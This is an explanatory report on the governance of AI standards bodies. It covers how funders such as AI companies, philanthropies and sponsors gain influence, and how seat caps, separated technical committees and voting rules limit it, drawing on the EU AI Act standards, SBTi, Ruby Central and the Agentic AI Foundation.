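# Governance of AI Standards Bodies: Separating Funders from Decisions, Entrenching Rules and Planning for Failure

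## What an AI standards body is and who pays for it

An AI standards body is an organisation that writes and maintains shared technical or conduct requirements for artificial intelligence, which others adopt voluntarily or because a law refers to them. A standard might set out how a company should manage the risks of a hiring algorithm, or the format in which an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks largely on its own) exchanges data with other software. The companies that build AI supply much of these bodies' money and many of their drafters, and the resulting standards then apply to those same companies. Many other industries write their standards this way. The arrangement raises the question of how a body can take companies' money without handing them its decisions, and how it can stay independent when its leadership changes or it loses its income.

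In this report, a funder is anyone whose money the body depends on, including member companies, sponsors, philanthropies, governments and businesses that owe a compulsory fee.

### From draft to standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document of rules or guidelines for repeated use that participants agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantive point, and it does not require unanimity. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi), which draws on 50 interviews with standards experts, uses this narrow definition. A broader definition also includes rules from business consortia and open-source communities. It is better for examining who funds and controls standards, because much of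 the practical rule-writing for AI happens outside the formal bodies.

Funders and the public sometimes want the same thing from a standard. When railways agree on a track gauge, for example, they all gain, and nobody has to push them into it. Roberts and Ziosi contrast such cases with standards that limit harm to outsiders, which companies typically adopt only under pressure from regulators or customers, or to protect their reputation. Much AI standards work concerns harm of that sort. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assign roles, run risk processes and keep improving them at each stage of development. These duties add to a company's costs, so it has a reason to want them light.

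The European process for making a standard follows the usual steps, with a government involved at the start and the end. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described this process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions.

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, which had set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.
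2. Experts, whom national standards bodies appoint, draft the text in working groups. Commission officials attend without a vote.
3. The draft goes out for public comment, national members vote on the final text, and CEN and CENELEC publish it.
4. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

ITU says a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. The European AI standards have taken longer. The European Commission requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April 2025 and then August 2025 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). They adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, according to the regulation database Digital Policy Alert, 38 months after the request. By then, EU lawmakers had postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, some to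 December 2027 and the rest to August 2028, citing the missing standards as one reason.

### How a voluntary document gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. Mueller and Yoo (2025), who defend private standards as a way to govern AI in *Taking Standards Seriously*, stress that market forces rather than state mandates drive most adoption. A buyer can write a standard into a contract, which obliges the supplier to comply. A dominant buyer can change a whole supply chain this way, though Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the method will work as well for AI, because developers sell the same model into so many sectors that no single customer has much influence. Certification also encourages adoption, since a company that has passed an audit can show the certificate to customers.

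Governments are also buyers, and *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report that Google's charitable arm paid for, lists procurement requirements among the ways a state can influence companies without commanding them. A World Trade Organization agreement adds some pressure by encouraging countries to base technical regulations on international standards, with broad exceptions.

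Standards get their strongest force from law. A statute can make a standard compulsory by naming it, but the EU uses a milder method, the presumption of conformity. The European Union (2024) wrote it into Article 40 of the AI Act, its general law on AI. If a high-risk system conforms to standards listed in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that it meets the Act's requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

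A company that sells software for screening job applicants, a use the Act treats as high-risk, will have to run a quality management system under Article 17 from 2 December 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes how the company can use that standard to show that it does. The Commission listed EN 18286 in October 2026, so once the obligation applies, an authority that doubts the quality management of a company following the standard will have to show what is wrong with it. Standards on data quality and human oversight were still in development in October 2026, and unless the Commission has listed them by the time the obligation applies, the company will have to make its own case on those subjects. It may also ignore EN 18286 and rely on its own reading of the law, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out, but it then loses the presumption of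 conformity.

The Commission can therefore keep a standard from being listed. It judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because that standard rests on a different idea of risk. Once a standard is listed, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission cannot rewrite a standard's technical content. As a fallback, it can issue "common specifications" of its own, but it said in its reply to the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so.

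Private organisations therefore draft texts with public legal effect, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained that outsiders could see little of the process. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent. It published a notice of the request two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

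### Four kinds of body

*Formal committees* belong to international or European organisations whose members are mostly national standards bodies. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the international committee for AI, and JTC 21 is its European counterpart. National members' subscriptions and document sales fund these organisations, and the EU also gives grants to the European ones. Employers generally pay for the time their experts spend on committee work.

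*Industry consortia and foundations* admit companies directly. For example, member companies' dues support the Agentic AI Foundation, which looks after shared protocols for AI agents.

*Government institutes*, such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, get their money from taxpayers. They mostly publish guidance and tests instead of consensus standards. Roberts and Ziosi found that such documents often serve the same purpose as consensus standards, and that this overlap is one reason companies are slow to adopt formal AI standards.

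*Self-regulatory bodies* set rules for an industry's members and check that the members follow them. For the most advanced AI, this is still a proposal, and the current example is the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In other self-regulated industries, the regulated firms usually fund the body through fees.

### Charter, board and committee

A body's charter consists of its founding documents. Articles of incorporation create the legal entity and state its purpose. Bylaws set who may join, how members fill board seats, and what majority each type of decision needs. Some bodies also have a trust deed, which binds trustees to use money or other property for a stated purpose. Working rules rank below the charter and cover participation, agendas, voting and intellectual property. Mueller and Yoo observe that these rules vary between bodies and can significantly affect what the standards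 contain.

The governing board has legal responsibility for the body, its budget and its officers. A technical committee decides the content of a standard, or which projects the body accepts. For example, the technical committee JTC 21 settles the wording of AI standards, while the boards of CEN and CENELEC are responsible for those organisations. In a consortium that keeps the two groups separate, a company can sit on the board and see how the consortium spends the company's dues without having a vote on any technical text.

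### Where the money comes from

Standards bodies live on some mix of six sources of income, and these differ most in how easily a payer can stop.

| Source | Who pays | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Dues | Member companies or national bodies, usually every year | A member leaves |
| Sponsorship | A company or philanthropy backing a project, event or post | The sponsor does not renew |
| Sale of documents | People who need the text | Buyers find it free elsewhere |
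| Grants | Governments or philanthropies, for a set task or period | The term runs out |
| Levy | Everyone whom a law or binding rule obliges to pay | Lawmakers or rule-makers change the rule |
| Endowment | Donors at the start, investment returns afterwards | Losses or overspending |

A levy is a fee that payers owe by law or binding rule and cannot withhold because they dislike a decision. Dues and sponsorship lack that protection. Document sales spread income over many small payers, so losing any one of them does little harm, but charging people to read a standard becomes harder as the standard gains legal weight. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a shop page, offers EN 18286 as a paid download. Yet the EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024, in a case brought by the campaign groups Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that an overriding public interest justified disclosing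 harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards once it has listed them.

### Why industry is hard to do without

Barring AI companies from funding or drafting standards would probably make the standards worse, because the firms that build large AI systems hold most of the knowledge about how those systems behave in development and use. The European Commission defended industry's central role to the Ombudsman on this ground, and added that companies are also the main users of the finished text. Companies will not use a standard they find unworkable unless a law compels them to. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, acknowledge that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those best placed to speak for society tend to lack the technical knowledge to write workable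 measures.

Public funding has not removed the barriers to taking part in standards work. The EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in European standardisation, and this covers every subject from toys to AI. A separate EU programme has divided a little over €7 million among more than 900 European experts, or roughly €8,000 each. ITU reports that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries still lack the money and time to participate. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that governments also currently struggle to provide the technical expertise and costly investment needed to oversee AI agents.

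A standards body that needs industry's help still has to decide how much power industry should have. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed every draft standard for the AI Act and found faults in their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. Reviewing drafts is a much smaller job than writing them, but the example shows that companies can provide expertise while others keep the power to approve standards. Funders can likewise provide money without having votes.

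### Three design problems

Those who fund a standards body may steer its decisions. If this becomes habitual, the result is capture, where a body meant to serve a wider public regularly serves the interests of those it regulates or those who pay it. A single decision that pleases a funder is weak evidence of capture, since the funder may have been right. Capture doesn't require bribery, because a committee that hears mainly from companies and knows its budget depends on them can gradually adopt their view in good faith.

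A standards body may lose sound protections because those in control can rewrite its rules. The amendment rule is the clause that says who may change the charter, and by what steps and majorities. An entrenched clause is harder to amend than the rest. Often it requires a supermajority, a set share of votes above one half. Every supermajority rule creates a blocking minority, the smallest number of votes that can stop a decision. If all members of a twelve-person board vote, a two-thirds rule requires eight votes to pass an amendment, so five members can block it. Under a three-quarters rule, four can block it. The higher threshold protects the clause from a temporary majority but also makes it easier for a few funders' representatives to keep a bad clause. Another possible requirement is the agreement of a consent holder, a person or body outside the governing board.

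The third problem is that the body may fail through insolvency, capture or a deadlock in which no side has enough votes to act. A reserve, money set aside to continue work after a loss of income, can delay insolvency but does little about capture or deadlock. If the licence permits, outsiders can make a fork, a copy of a standard or software project that they continue independently. The charter can also provide for a successor body, an organisation named or chosen in advance to take over the work. Whether others can continue the work depends largely on who owns the text. Experts who contribute to CEN and CENELEC standards assign the exploitation rights to those organisations for the benefit of their national members, so if both bodies stopped work, outside engineers would not be free to publish the next version of EN 18286.

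## How a funder gains influence over a standard

A funder can influence a standard by buying a seat or a vote, by paying the experts who write the text, by giving money only for projects it favours, or by threatening to stop paying. Outsiders can often spot a purchased seat in a body's published rules. A threat can be harder to detect because it may be made only in a phone call, and it leaves the least evidence when the body gives in at once.

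### Buying a seat or a vote

In many consortia, a company that pays a membership fee gets a seat on a decision-making group. Some bodies do this openly. The largest sponsors of the Agentic AI Foundation, for example, get seats on its governing board. A seat on a technical committee gives a company more direct influence over the wording of a standard. If the committee works by consensus, that seat can give the company more influence than a single vote would, because one persistent objection can delay a text that everyone else accepts.

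National standards bodies cast the votes on European standards, but companies can join those bodies. Camille Dornier, who followed the AI committee JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, said in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) that a company pays a national body's membership fee and then asks to join the national delegation. If it has branches in several EU countries, it can do the same in each. A company with offices in six countries can therefore have staff in six national discussions of how to vote, compared with one for a start-up with a single office.

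Some of these employees go on to lead delegations. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21. The group also obtained membership information for three national AI committees and put the share of experts representing corporate interests at 56% in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Its interviewees suggested that large companies also pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

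An outsider can detect a purchased seat by comparing the fee schedule and the bylaws with the list of board members. This works well for a consortium that publishes all three. It works poorly for JTC 21, because the chair introduces speakers only by name and country, and consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

### Paying the experts who attend

An employer that pays an expert to attend years of drafting meetings has someone there who knows its products and will notice any clause that would be expensive to follow. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standards work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and everyone else then edits that company's document. The company has less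 to change if the finished standard stays close to its policy.

Corporate Europe Observatory tried to find out who employs the experts on JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, and the committee's secretariat did not answer a request for one. The group therefore searched online, mainly on LinkedIn, for people who said they were involved. It found 143 and sorted them by employer.

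| Employer | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Outside these four groups | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for US companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM. More than half worked for European companies, most of which had a single representative.

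People who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may differ from those who don't, and a consultant looking for clients has a reason to advertise it. The sample also misses many members. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, including all 143 people in the sample, 57 would be missing. The corporate share would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and about 68% if all of them did. The sample alone cannot establish a corporate majority, although the Commission conceded in the same reply that industry still supplied most participants.

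A year later, in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission reported a different mix of experts. It cited a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The figures may differ because membership changed, company employees were less inclined to answer, or some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform.

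Even a perfect count would be of little use in judging who shaped the text, because it gives the same weight to an expert who wrote half a draft and one who never spoke. It also treats colleagues as independent of each other. One anonymous expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory how people from seven countries raised their hands and made similar points, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager." Dornier had also seen an expert defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who was representing another country.

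Counting members can also understate the influence of small firms and unions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the JTC 21 working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. A chair can affect which comments get discussion time and how a dispute ends, so one chair may have more influence than several ordinary members.

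To see who shaped a standard, a researcher would need the successive drafts, the comments on each and the names of the commenters' employers. The researcher could then trace a sentence from a company's internal policy into the final text. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the participating organisations, and under their code of conduct participants must not reveal who said what without consent. The internal platform records which national body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer.

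CEN and CENELEC defended their practice in an annex to the Commission's reply. They pointed out that anyone with an interest can comment on a draft through a national member during the public enquiry, and said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. Their examples were a committee website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. None of these identifies the employers behind particular changes, and the enquiry begins only when the committee has a complete text.

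The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, took this secrecy seriously. Her letter of 30 April 2026 to the Commission's president, published as *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), noted that the EU's Court of Justice had required access to approved standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She later cleared the Commission of maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to bring in more civil-society experts. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that large technology companies dominate the drafting.

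### Setting the agenda through earmarked grants

An earmarked grant pays for a named project. The funder affects which drafts get written, even if it never comments on one, because the body can hire staff and hold meetings for the funded project while others wait. Governments do this openly. The European Commission, which helps to fund CEN and CENELEC, sent them a request listing ten aspects of AI on which it wanted standards.

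The same thing can happen when nobody pays. Ruby Central, a US non-profit that supports the programming language Ruby, put two projects on its January 2025 roadmap: a simple installer for Ruby and a faster version of its package software. Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) records that it found no grant or sponsor for either, and neither received funding. There is no sign that a sponsor wanted to block them. In July 2025, two engineers with ties to Ruby Central began building a similar installer outside the organisation, and their work later contributed to a bitter dispute.

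An outsider can look for this kind of influence by comparing the purpose and date of each grant with the body's work programme. If a project appears soon after a grant for it, the funder may have chosen the subject, although the body may equally have had the idea first and then sought funding. Projects that never started are harder to find unless the body publishes its unfunded plans.

### The Science Based Targets initiative and its donors

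A standards body may also depend on a philanthropy simply because it has few other sources of income. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) sets rules for companies' climate targets and checks whether those targets fit the goals of the Paris Agreement. A carbon credit, or offset, represents an emissions reduction made by someone else. SBTi's rules matter financially because a company that could count cheap credits towards its target would have to cut fewer of its own emissions.

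On 9 April 2024 SBTi's board of trustees announced that it intended to let companies use such credits against their Scope 3 emissions, which come from suppliers and from customers' use of products. These make up most of many companies' total emissions. SBTi's existing rules did not let companies count offsets as emission cuts. In a letter, staff objected that the trustees had bypassed them and the normal process for changing a standard, and called for resignations. Within days the board clarified that the existing rules still applied and that any change would go through that process.

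The Bezos Earth Fund, the climate philanthropy of Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, had hosted a meeting on carbon credits shortly before the announcement. The Earth Fund and the IKEA Foundation were SBTi's two core funders, and The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had supplied 61% of SBTi's funding in the previous year. The Earth Fund had also publicly backed a US-led plan to finance clean energy through carbon credits.

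SBTi depended on a donor with a known position, and the donor brought people together on the subject before the trustees acted, but those facts don't show that the fund asked for the announcement or that the trustees made it to please the fund. Trustees who believed that credits would bring more companies into the scheme could have made the same decision. The staff's objection is stronger evidence that something had gone wrong, because they could observe the breach of procedure for themselves, but it doesn't identify the cause.

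The Earth Fund's support then ended, and when this became public in early 2025, some observers thought the fund was retreating from climate work under the new Trump administration. SBTi said a three-year grant had ended on schedule in 2024. A grant that expires as agreed is not a punishment, but losing a core funder this way can hurt as much as a cancellation, and a body that hopes for renewal has a reason to avoid offending the donor in the final year. An outsider looking for this kind of pressure could compare the dates when large grants expire with the dates of contested decisions.

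### Threatening to withdraw

A funder can influence any decision by threatening to leave, even on a subject it has never funded. The threat is stronger when the funder provides a larger share of the body's income. Accounting standard setters have also faced threats to their budgets, but the most detailed recent example is a software dispute involving Ruby Central.

Ruby programmers share code in packages called gems, which they install with the programs RubyGems and Bundler. Most people download gems from the server RubyGems.org. Ruby Central ran the server and paid some of the developers who maintained the programs. Those developers believed the community owned the programs' source code. The server and the source code were hard to separate in practice because the same account on GitHub, a site for hosting code, controlled access to both. Ruby Central does not write formal standards, but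 a change to these programs affects how nearly every Ruby developer distributes software.

By the summer of 2025 Ruby Central was short of money. In June a committee that oversaw its open-source budget discussed cutting monthly maintenance spending from $22,000 to $12,000. The forecast for that plan still included a $250,000 pledge from the company that makes Sidekiq, a popular Ruby program. The company withdrew the pledge because Ruby Central had given a conference platform to David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, and the board learned of the loss on 1 August. The pledge would have covered almost a year of maintenance at the old rate. Ruby Central had launched an appeal for smaller supporters in July, estimating that about 110 of them would cover its annual goals for operations and maintenance, but it had little time to find them.

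The software developer Joel Drapper argued in *Shopify, pulling strings at Ruby Central, forces Bundler and RubyGems takeover* that Sidekiq's exit left Ruby Central almost entirely dependent on Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company that relies heavily on Ruby. If so, one funder's protest strengthened another's position. Drapper spoke to about a dozen people directly involved and watched a recording of a key meeting. By his account, Shopify told Ruby Central to take full control of the code by a deadline or lose its funding, and demanded that it exclude André Arko, who had worked on RubyGems for more than a decade.

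The removals took place over about ten days in September:

1. On 10 September a maintainer with administrative rights, acting at Ruby Central's request, reduced the access of Arko and two other developers, Samuel Giddins and Martin Emde. He restored it on 16 September after they objected.
2. On 17 September several maintainers told Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, that they rejected its control of the GitHub account. They suggested that it make its own copy of the code it needed.
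3. On 18 September the board decided to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the server, along with their ability to change the code. Haught carried this out but, by mistake, cut off four developers completely.
4. Further removals followed that night and the next day. Most affected people who had been inactive for years, but they also included Ellen Dash, who had contributed recently and who made the dispute public on 19 September.

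The remaining members of the group that called itself "the maintainers" then left in protest.

Ruby Central published its own explanation in March 2026. Richard Schneeman, who had joined the committee after the removals, spent more than 20 hours on interviews and follow-up and checked people's accounts against messages and access logs. He traced the dispute to the departure of Arko and Giddins. Arko had resigned as a paid adviser in June over the invitation to Heinemeier Hansson but kept some paid on-call work. Giddins gave notice in August. The two had been building rv, a tool for managing Ruby software, and announced it on 25 August. The next day Haught wrote to the committee that he had already been planning to speed up Arko's removal. Schneeman also described a proposal from Arko's consultancy to pay for on-call work in return for access to server logs, which raised privacy concerns and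 added to the mistrust.

These dates weaken the simplest version of Drapper's story. One of Drapper's sources said that during the Rails World conference, which began on 4 September, Ruby Central received an offer of long-term support on condition that certain maintainers left. Haught's message came nine days before the conference began. Schneeman interviewed five people who had attended a meeting there and concluded that the outcome would have been the same without the meeting.

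Schneeman's account mentions no ultimatum from a sponsor, but there is good evidence of a funding deadline. Freedom Dumlao, a board member, wrote publicly on 21 September that Ruby Central had to put controls in place or lose the funding that kept its services running, and that the board had been working with less than 24 hours left. Dumlao did not name the funder. Drapper's identification of Shopify and the claim that it wanted Arko gone both rest on unnamed sources. Drapper, who worked for Shopify from 2017 to 2022, could not establish how each board member voted. Schneeman was writing for the organisation whose conduct he was examining, and he described the board's actions only as those of a group.

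Both accounts may be partly right. Haught and the committee wanted Arko and Giddins out before the conference, and a funding deadline could explain why the board acted before it had agreements with the other developers or a clear plan for separating the code from the server. The board's minutes and its correspondence with sponsors would be the best evidence for or against this inference.

The removals did not give Ruby Central lasting control of the code. In October 2025 some of the former maintainers opened gem.coop, a rival server offering the same packages. The software's open licence let them reuse the code without Ruby Central's permission, but the standard tools still downloaded packages from RubyGems.org unless users changed a setting. Later that month Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the Ruby core team, which develops the language, would take over RubyGems and Bundler.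 Ruby Central went on running RubyGems.org. By March 2026 the committee overseeing Ruby Central's open-source budget had shrunk from three people to one, Schneeman.

Outsiders are unlikely to see a threat like this, but they are more likely to notice a sudden deadline, a skipped procedure, or officials giving different reasons for the same decision. For instance, Haught told the developers that the board had forced him to act because of legal risk, while Dumlao wrote about funding. Each sign can have an innocent cause, so it helps to know how much of the body's income each payer provided at the time.

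### Dependence without a right to decide

None of these funders had a formal right to make the decision in dispute. Companies have no vote of their own on a European AI standard, and the Bezos Earth Fund could not change SBTi's rules. Shopify came closest, because one of its employees, Ufuk Kayserilioglu, sat on both Ruby Central's board and its open-source committee, but he was one of seven board members. The funders had leverage because the bodies depended on them. JTC 21 needed the companies' experts, and SBTi and Ruby Central each relied on very few funders for money. How far the funders used that leverage is uncertain, especially at SBTi, but a rule that only denied them a vote would not have removed the dependence in any of the three cases.

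## Keeping funders out of the seats that decide

A standards body cannot stop funders from threatening to leave, but it can decide in advance who votes if one does. Some bodies sell seats on the governing board but leave technical decisions to people the board does not choose. Others limit how many seats one employer's staff can fill, or accept sponsorship without giving the sponsor a seat. Under the strictest arrangement, someone independent of the funders chooses the members.

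### Sold seats beside self-governing projects

The Agentic AI Foundation hosts ten open-source projects for building and connecting AI agents. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it in December 2025 as a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses shared software projects. The best known of the ten is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI systems to reach outside data and tools. Anthropic developed and donated MCP.

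Companies pay for membership in tiers. In December 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation offered these terms to companies that already belonged to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Price | Part in governance |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate a candidate for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by headcount | May nominate people for committees and join working groups |
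| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and governments) | Free | No vote and no board seat |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Block, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg hold all eight of the Agentic AI Foundation's platinum places, so a ninth company cannot buy one. A gold member pays 57% as much as a platinum member for a chance at the one seat that gold members share, which an executive from Shopify holds. In April 2026 the foundation promised platinum members "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects" on its *Members* page. By December it had changed this to "direct input" on strategy, project approvals and policy, removing the mention of the budget but keeping the guaranteed seat.

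The same eight companies fill the technical committee. David Nalley of AWS, who chairs the governing board, reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that the board had appointed one representative of each platinum member to set the entry requirements for projects and review applications. In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's list of committee members still had one representative of each, with a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. Anyone can watch the committee's fortnightly meetings, which the foundation also records.

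To join, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members and then the board's approval, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants. Five of the eight platinum companies can therefore approve a project at the first stage, and four can block one by voting no or not voting. The board is a weak check on the committee because the same companies hold nearly all the board seats. The LF AI & Data Foundation, a sister organisation, divides this power more widely. Its *Election Process and Guidelines* (2025) gives votes on the technical committee to established projects as well as top-tier members, and the committee's chair also votes on the governing board.

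The platinum companies also approve changes to the entry rules. In September 2026 they added a "Sandbox" stage for young projects, which get a home but no funding. Surtani (2026) explained in *Catch Them Early* that a project can move up to the next stage, Growth, only if two unaffiliated organisations use it in production and at least two have contributed code over six months. These tests make it harder for one company to bring in a project that serves only that company. But a project must also persuade a member of the technical committee to sponsor its growth plan, and every member represents a platinum company.

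Model Context Protocol (2025) explained when it joined that the governing board decides on budgets, investments, recruitment of members and new projects, while each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction. Under the protocol's current rules, places in its technical leadership belong to individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. Maintainers look after particular parts of the project. Core Maintainers steer the specification and can overrule Maintainers by majority vote. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. None of these positions has a term limit.

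A platinum company therefore cannot buy a vote on the text of MCP, but its staff can still hold a great deal of power over it. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in April that Den Delimarsky of Anthropic would become the second Lead Maintainer, alongside David Soria Parra, who also works for Anthropic. Employees of one funder hold the final veto, although they gained it through their work on the protocol and not through their employer's dues. The technical and funding bodies also overlap, although they are formally separate. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is a Core Maintainer and, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page, a member of the board that controls the money.

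This matters less for MCP than it would for a safety standard, because companies mostly want MCP to work with everyone else's products. If the same eight companies voted on how thoroughly to test their own models for dangerous abilities, they would all have a reason to prefer cheaper tests.

### Votes weighted by dues

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is one of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Companies can join it directly. Their dues rise with their turnover, and members that pay more have more votes in weighted ballots. The 2022 edition of its rules covered budget contributions, countries' votes and individual members' votes in three separate annexes (ETSI, 2022).

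ETSI tries to reach consensus first. If that fails and it holds a weighted vote, a proposal has traditionally needed 71% of the votes cast to pass. Suppose two large companies have 15 votes each and 70 small firms have one each, for a total of 100. If all the small firms support a proposal and both large companies oppose it, the proposal gets 70 votes and fails. The two companies can therefore block any proposal by voting together, though they need votes from small firms to pass one.

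The European Commission complained in its 2022 standardisation strategy that rules like ETSI's "allow an uneven voting power to certain corporate interests". EU lawmakers responded with Regulation 2022/2480, which has applied since July 2023. Where the Commission has requested a standard, only representatives of national standards bodies may now decide:

- whether to accept the request, and how to carry it out
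- whether to start the new pieces of work that the request requires
- whether to adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standard

National delegations already voted on ETSI's formal European Standards, so the regulation made the most difference at earlier stages, where companies could previously help decide whether work began. ETSI still lets companies vote on work that the Commission has not requested.

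The regulation changed less at CEN, where national bodies already cast the votes. According to its *Voting policy*, CEN now counts votes on requested standards twice, the second time to check whether the result holds among one class of national members. ETSI has since shortened its procedure for national votes, which suggests that taking decisions away from companies had slowed the process.

The regulation ended the direct link between dues and votes for the standards that matter most in EU law, but companies can still gain influence by paying people to attend meetings. They draft the text in ETSI's committees and can join the national bodies that vote on it, as large technology companies have done with the European AI standards.

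### Caps on members from one employer

Some bodies limit that influence by capping how many people from one employer can serve. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's core protocols, has no corporate members. A nominating committee chooses most of its leaders, including the group that approves standards. Under RFC 8713, the IETF's 2020 rules for this process, the committee has ten voting members, drawn at random from volunteers who have taken part in recent work. No more than two may have the same primary affiliation. If a third is drawn, the organisers skip that person and take the next eligible name.

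The random draw makes it hard for a company to place a particular employee on the committee, and the cap limits how much it gains by encouraging many employees to volunteer. A company that supplied 30% of the volunteers would get three of the ten places on average without the cap, but can get at most two with it. A separate body must then confirm the committee's choices.

The Python Steering Council, which has the final say over the programming language, also allows two people per employer, but it has only five seats. The limit therefore gives much weaker protection, because two employers could hold four of the five seats, compared with four of the ten on the IETF's committee. Python's core developers elect the council under PEP 13, the project's governance document. If three of the five leading candidates work for one employer, the lowest-placed of the three loses the seat to the next candidate.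 If a council member changes jobs and breaks the limit, someone has to resign.

A cap also depends on how the body defines an employer, since a company might pay a consultant, own a subsidiary with another name or fund a researcher's university post. AEP, a project that publishes design rules for software interfaces, limits any organisation to a third of its steering committee. If there is a dispute about what counts as the same organisation, the committee votes, and members from the organisations concerned may join the discussion but not the vote. This stops them from deciding their own case, though the other members can judge only the connections they know about.

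Even a perfectly enforced cap only prevents one company from dominating a committee. Nine competitors that share an interest in lighter duties could still dominate it together.

### Sponsorship that buys no vote

The Apache Software Foundation, a US charity that supports hundreds of open-source projects, gives corporate sponsors thanks and publicity but no seat or vote. Only individuals can be members, and existing members elect new ones for their contributions. The members elect a nine-person board each year. Each project has a management committee that also consists of individuals.

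Apache and the Agentic AI Foundation both let individuals run the technical projects, but no company can buy a say in the Apache board's decisions about the budget or which projects to accept. Nalley was Apache's president for four years before he became chair of the Agentic AI Foundation's board, so the newer foundation's leaders know Apache's approach well. They had a financial reason to choose differently, because eight platinum members at $350,000 each bring in $2.8 million, and a company may pay less if it gets only thanks instead of a guaranteed board seat.

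Under Apache's rule, sponsors can still employ the people who do the work. If a company pays ten skilled developers to work full time on a project, some of them will probably earn places on the project's committee. A large sponsor can also still threaten to leave, and only more secure income, such as a levy, can solve that problem.

### Counting the funders who must agree

For each arrangement, the table gives the smallest number of funders that could control a nine-seat committee if all their representatives voted together. In this example, every member votes and ordinary decisions need a majority of five. Important decisions need two thirds, or six votes, so four members can block an important decision.

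| How members get their seats | Funders needed for a majority | Funders needed to block a two-thirds decision |
|---|---|---|
| Seats for sale, with no limit per buyer | 1 | 1 |
| Seats for sale, one per company | 5 | 4 |
| Election, with a cap of two per employer | 3 | 2 |
| Independent appointment of people without ties to funders | No number is enough | No number is enough |

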